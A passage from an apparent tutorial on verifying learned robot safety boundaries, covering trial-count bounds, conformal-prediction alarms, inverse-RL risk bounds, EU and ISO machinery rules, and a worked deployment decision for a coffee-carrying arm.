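| A forbidden region with a measurable edge | The position of the edge and an accurate model of the robot | Any of the above with a barrier-function filter | The edge is in the wrong place, or the robot gets stuck |
| A forbidden region that is recognisable only in images | Varied robot recordings and labelled failures | Any of the above with a filter based on a world model | The model misjudges an unfamiliar scene |

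## Deciding what the trained policy can be trusted to do

A policy trained by any of these methods can still enter the region, so the team has to decide where the robot may run and who has to watch it. For that they need a bounded claim, which names the task, the conditions, the event they counted and a limit on how often it happens. For example, trials can support or refute the claim that "on this desk, at this speed, the mug passes over the laptop in fewer than 1% of deliveries, with 95% confidence", but "the robot avoids laptops" is too vague to test.

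### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the robot makes n deliveries and its log shows no intrusion. If the true chance of an intrusion were p per delivery, the chance of n clean ones would be (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for demonstrations that all miss a region. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials | Upper limit with no intrusion | Upper limit with one intrusion |
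|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limits. These limits apply to a single delivery, and the risk grows with the number of deliveries. A robot with a true intrusion rate of 1% per delivery has a 63% chance of at least one intrusion in 100 deliveries.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Robot trials often violate this assumption because a robot tends to do the same thing in the same situation. If the team runs 60 trials as five repeats of 12 desk layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the mug crosses the laptop, they have only 12 independent results, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 22%.

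Testing several policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence from a clean test. A policy that intrudes in 5% of deliveries has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 trials without an intrusion. If a team tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. The team should therefore choose the policy first and then test it on new trials. If they retrain it after an intrusion, the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

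The limit also holds only if the conditions in use match those in the trials, including the mix of tasks, layouts, speeds and lighting. In a new room, the camera images may differ from anything in training, and the intrusion rate could be as high as 100%. If one delivery in ten moves to such a room, an overall limit of 4.9% rises to 14.4%. Moving the furniture in the old room can have the same effect.

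### Calibrating an alarm on past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can limit how often an alarm misses an error. For example, suppose a supervisor has stopped 19 runs because the mug was getting too close to the laptop, at distances between 4 and 14 centimetres. The team sets the alarm to sound at 14 centimetres, the largest of these distances. If the next error is comparable with the past ones, each of the 20 distances, including the new one, is equally likely to be the largest. The supervisor would stop the new run before the alarm sounds only if the new distance is the largest, so the alarm catches the error with a probability of at least 19/20.

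In general, the team scores N past errors, chooses an acceptable miss rate ε and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

The calculation works for a distribution of any shape, but k can't exceed N. A miss rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 errors, and the lowest miss rate that nine errors can support is 10%.

The 19/20 is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the team might have collected, and an unlucky set produces a worse alarm. With 95% confidence, the alarm in this example misses no more than 14.6% of future errors. Running 19 trials without a failure would give the same limit on the failure rate.

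### Learning the alarm from human flags

Danger often depends on more than one distance. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, learn a region of suspect states from the runs that a person stops. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. For each error state xᵢ, the algorithm finds the distance αᵢ to the nearest other error state. It sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest as a radius r. The suspected unsafe region is then

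C = all states x within distance r of at least one xᵢ

The alarm sounds when the robot enters region C. Feldman and colleagues prove that, on average, the alarm misses at most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. They use the same errors to define the region and set its size, so they don't have to hold any back for calibration. A second version of the algorithm, which subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, produced fewer false alarms in their tests.

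They then gave a drone a backup controller that steers it towards a recorded safe flight when its planned path enters the region C. In simulation, the drone had to cross a room with four obstacles that its planner didn't know about. Without the backup controller, it collided in 52% of runs. With the controller, a region learned from 25 collisions and ε set to 0.1, it collided in 14% of 50 test runs.

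Simply constraining the ordinary planner to stay out of C worked less well, with collisions in 32% of runs. C covered the places where the old policy had failed, but the new policy collided elsewhere, mostly at the corners of obstacles. So a region calibrated on one policy's errors loses its guarantee once the team uses it in training or planning.

For the hardware test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 for errors such as flying too low over a table or through a ladder. The modified drone then made 30 real flights, five for each of six pairs of start and goal. It avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had flagged, for example by flying higher over the table and not going through the ladder. Its danger score, which measures how closely a state resembles the past errors, generally stayed below the alarm threshold. The researchers attribute the times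 it exceeded the threshold to differences between the simulator and the real drone.

The flights show that the method can work on a real drone, but they are weak evidence about its failure rate. Feldman and colleagues compared them with simulated rather than real flights of the original policy, and don't report how many of the 30 a person would have stopped. Even 30 clean flights would leave an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, almost twice their 5% target. If the start and goal determined the result, the 30 flights would provide only six independent results, and the limit would be 39%.

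### Missed errors, total errors and prevented errors

The guarantee limits the share of errors that the alarm misses, but it doesn't limit how often errors happen. If β is the original policy's error rate,

P(error without an alarm) ≤ εβ

For the simulated drone, this is 0.1 × 0.52, or 5.2% of runs. The original policy still makes errors in 52% of runs, and most of these errors come with an alarm.

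An alarm also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid the error. The drone's 14% collision rate was well above 5.2%, although the rates came close to εβ over 20 repetitions of the experiment. Feldman and colleagues call εβ a heuristic limit for the modified policy, because it assumes that the backup controller rarely fails. Under the proof, an alarm counts even if it sounds at the moment of the error, when it is too late to act. Labellers can provide some warning time by stopping runs early, while the robot can still turn away. The guarantee also holds with any number of false alarms, since an alarm that sounds constantly never misses an error.

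Changed conditions weaken the guarantee by an amount that depends on how different the new errors are. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new errors, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, the miss rate can rise to

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

With 25 past errors, an ε of 0.05 and a d of 0.1, the limit rises from 5% to 23%. (The paper prints the coverage inequality reversed, but its proof supports the direction used here.) In simulation, the miss rate stayed near 5% when the drone's starting positions changed, as long as the data included collisions from both sides of the room. When the data came from only one side, the miss rate rose steeply as more flights started on the other side. For a laptop, the past errors should therefore include approaches from every direction the arm might use.

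### Bounding the loss when the reward is uncertain

A team can also estimate how bad a policy might be before running it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw many rewards from the posterior given the demonstrations, calculate the policy's regret (which they call its loss) under each, and sort the results. The 95th percentile is the *value at risk*, which the loss exceeds under only 5% of the plausible rewards. With 1,000 independent samples, their algorithm allows for sampling error by taking the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

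In the earlier example, the penalty for each step over the laptop could be 0, 1 or 3, with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21% after one demonstration and one comparison. Under these penalties, route A loses 0, 2 or 10 respectively compared with the best route, so its value at risk is 10. Route B loses 2 if the penalty is 0 and nothing otherwise, so its value at risk is 2. A cautious team would choose route B without knowing the exact penalty.

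Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds. It was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of them, and it was about seven times tighter with nine demonstrations than with one. An older theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match what theirs achieved with one. In a driving simulator, they used one safe demonstration to rank three policies. The value-at-risk bound correctly ranked the policy that avoided other cars first. A simpler method, which compared how often each feature occurred, ranked a policy that ignored other cars above it, because that policy's lane use was closer to the demonstration's and collisions were too rare to affect the comparison much.

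*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2019)* uses the same bound to request further demonstrations where a wrong reward could cause the greatest loss. Yang and colleagues, whose barrier-function method appeared in the previous section, object that such bounds provide no way to specify what the robot must never do. A policy with a low average loss can still, on rare occasions, seriously intrude into a region it should avoid.

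The bound also depends on how careful the algorithm assumes the demonstrator was. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the demonstrator's actions random but set the algorithm to expect near-perfect ones, the bound often fell below the true loss.

The bound also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so it can't account for a missing feature. Suppose the features include length but not the laptop, and the demonstrations come from a desk where the shortest route was clear. Every plausible reward then favours short routes, so the calculated loss of crossing a laptop on another desk is 0. If the person's true penalty is 3 for each of the 4 steps across the laptop, the actual loss is 10.

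### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a robot "avoids the region" combines three claims: the policy follows the learned signal, the signal matches what the person wants, and the person's judgement covers the hazard. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee near a laptop. If the learned boundary is 15 centimetres from the laptop and the mug never comes closer, that supports the first claim. If the owner wanted 20 centimetres, the second claim is false. If the owner chose 20 centimetres after watching slow runs, but coffee splashes 30 centimetres when the arm brakes suddenly, the third claim is false even if the robot does exactly what the owner asked.

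Trials that use the learned cost to count intrusions test only the first claim. To test the second claim too, the team needs the owner to judge the runs or confirm a distance that the team then measures independently. The reward tests described earlier help locate a mismatch, but they don't show how often the trained policy will exploit it. People can also mark a boundary without the robot making a dangerous run. Yang and colleagues had participants move their own arms around a stationary robot holding a cup to show which distances felt nearly dangerous.

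The third claim needs evidence from outside the preference data. The team has to measure the splash, the braking distance and the reach of the robot's elbow, and consider what happens if the gripper loses power. They also can't use a limit for one claim as a limit for all three. A policy that enters the learned region in fewer than 1% of runs may still go, in every run, into an area that the person wants it to avoid but the algorithm missed.

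### What the standards and the law require

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the text consolidated on 29 May 2026. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Its annex on design requirements defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. Keeping coffee off a laptop is therefore probably not a safety function in itself, but keeping hot coffee away from a person may well be.

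Learned safety functions face stricter checks. The regulation's higher-risk categories include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and similar systems built into machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, states that manufacturers must have products in these categories assessed by a third party. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer whose network stops learning before delivery should get legal advice on whether these categories cover it.

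The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment. They must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to correct the machine at any time. A home robot that keeps adjusting a protective boundary to its owner's latest preferences would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Machinery specially built for research and temporary laboratory use is exempt. This exemption probably covers many of the experiments described so far, but not a product based on them.

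ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public. It has a clause on safety functions, including their performance, fault detection and settings, and a mandatory annex on them. No clause or annex title mentions machine learning. Under the standard, only an application can be validated as collaborative, not a robot alone, so the same arm may need a new assessment when it starts carrying hot drinks. The standard excludes service robots and household products, so a mug-carrying arm in a home would need a different standard.

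The earlier edition of ISO 10218 required nearly all safety functions to have a backup channel and meet the same reliability level, PL d. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the new edition largely replaces that requirement with a separate level for each function. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robotics supplier KEBA, Markus Winter says the backup channel is no longer compulsory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough. IBF Solutions also reports that the standard gained harmonised status under the old directive on 7 September 2026.

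Performance level d (PL d) means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that only by running the system without a failure would take about 3 million hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability and layout of the components. The calculation covers faults in the control system, but it doesn't show that a network has learned the boundary in the right place.

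### A decision for the mug-carrying arm

Suppose the laptop's owner accepts a crossing in at most 1% of deliveries while someone is watching and 0.1% when nobody is. The team agrees on these limits before testing. It varies the laptop's position independently in every trial, measures distances with a separate camera and lets the owner confirm the boundary. Everyone stays out of the arm's reach during the trials.

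| Proposed use | Result of the trials | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested desk at 0.25 m/s, supervised | 300 trials, no crossings | 1.0% | Allow |
| Tested desk at 0.25 m/s, unsupervised | The same 300 trials | 1.0% | Refuse until 2,995 clean trials |
| Tested desk at 0.5 m/s, supervised | 60 trials, no crossings | 4.9% | Continue testing with a foam block |
| Second table, with the longer detour | 20 trials, one crossing | 22% | Refuse and retrain |
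| Another room | None | None | Test from the beginning |

The alarm from the earlier example sounds when the arm is 14 centimetres from the laptop. At the lower speed, the arm travels 7.5 centimetres during a supervisor's 0.3-second reaction time and another 3 while braking, so it stops about 3 centimetres short of the laptop. At the higher speed, it travels 27.5 centimetres with the same reaction time and braking included, so it reaches the laptop. Even an automatic stop with a 0.1-second delay would need 17.5 centimetres. The alarm's miss rate may also not hold at the higher speed, because the 19 past errors came from slow runs and a supervisor would probably stop a faster run sooner.

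Supervision therefore adds some protection at 0.25 metres per second, but the permission is based on the 300 trials. Multiplying the 1% limit by the alarm's 5% miss rate wouldn't justify leaving the robot unattended, because the calculation assumes every alarm leads to a successful stop.

Supervised deliveries can count towards the 2,995 trials if the policy and conditions stay the same. At 40 deliveries a day, the remaining 2,695 would take 68 days. If the supervisor stops a run, the team has to count it as a crossing unless they can show that the arm would have turned away. One crossing in the first 300 trials would have raised the limit to 1.6% and ruled out even supervised use. A new test that allows for one crossing needs 473 trials to support the 1% limit.

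None of these results is enough to justify letting the arm carry hot coffee within reach of a person. That requires protection that works even when the learned policy is wrong, such as a monitored speed limit, a separate sensor that stops the arm when someone approaches, and a lid on the mug.
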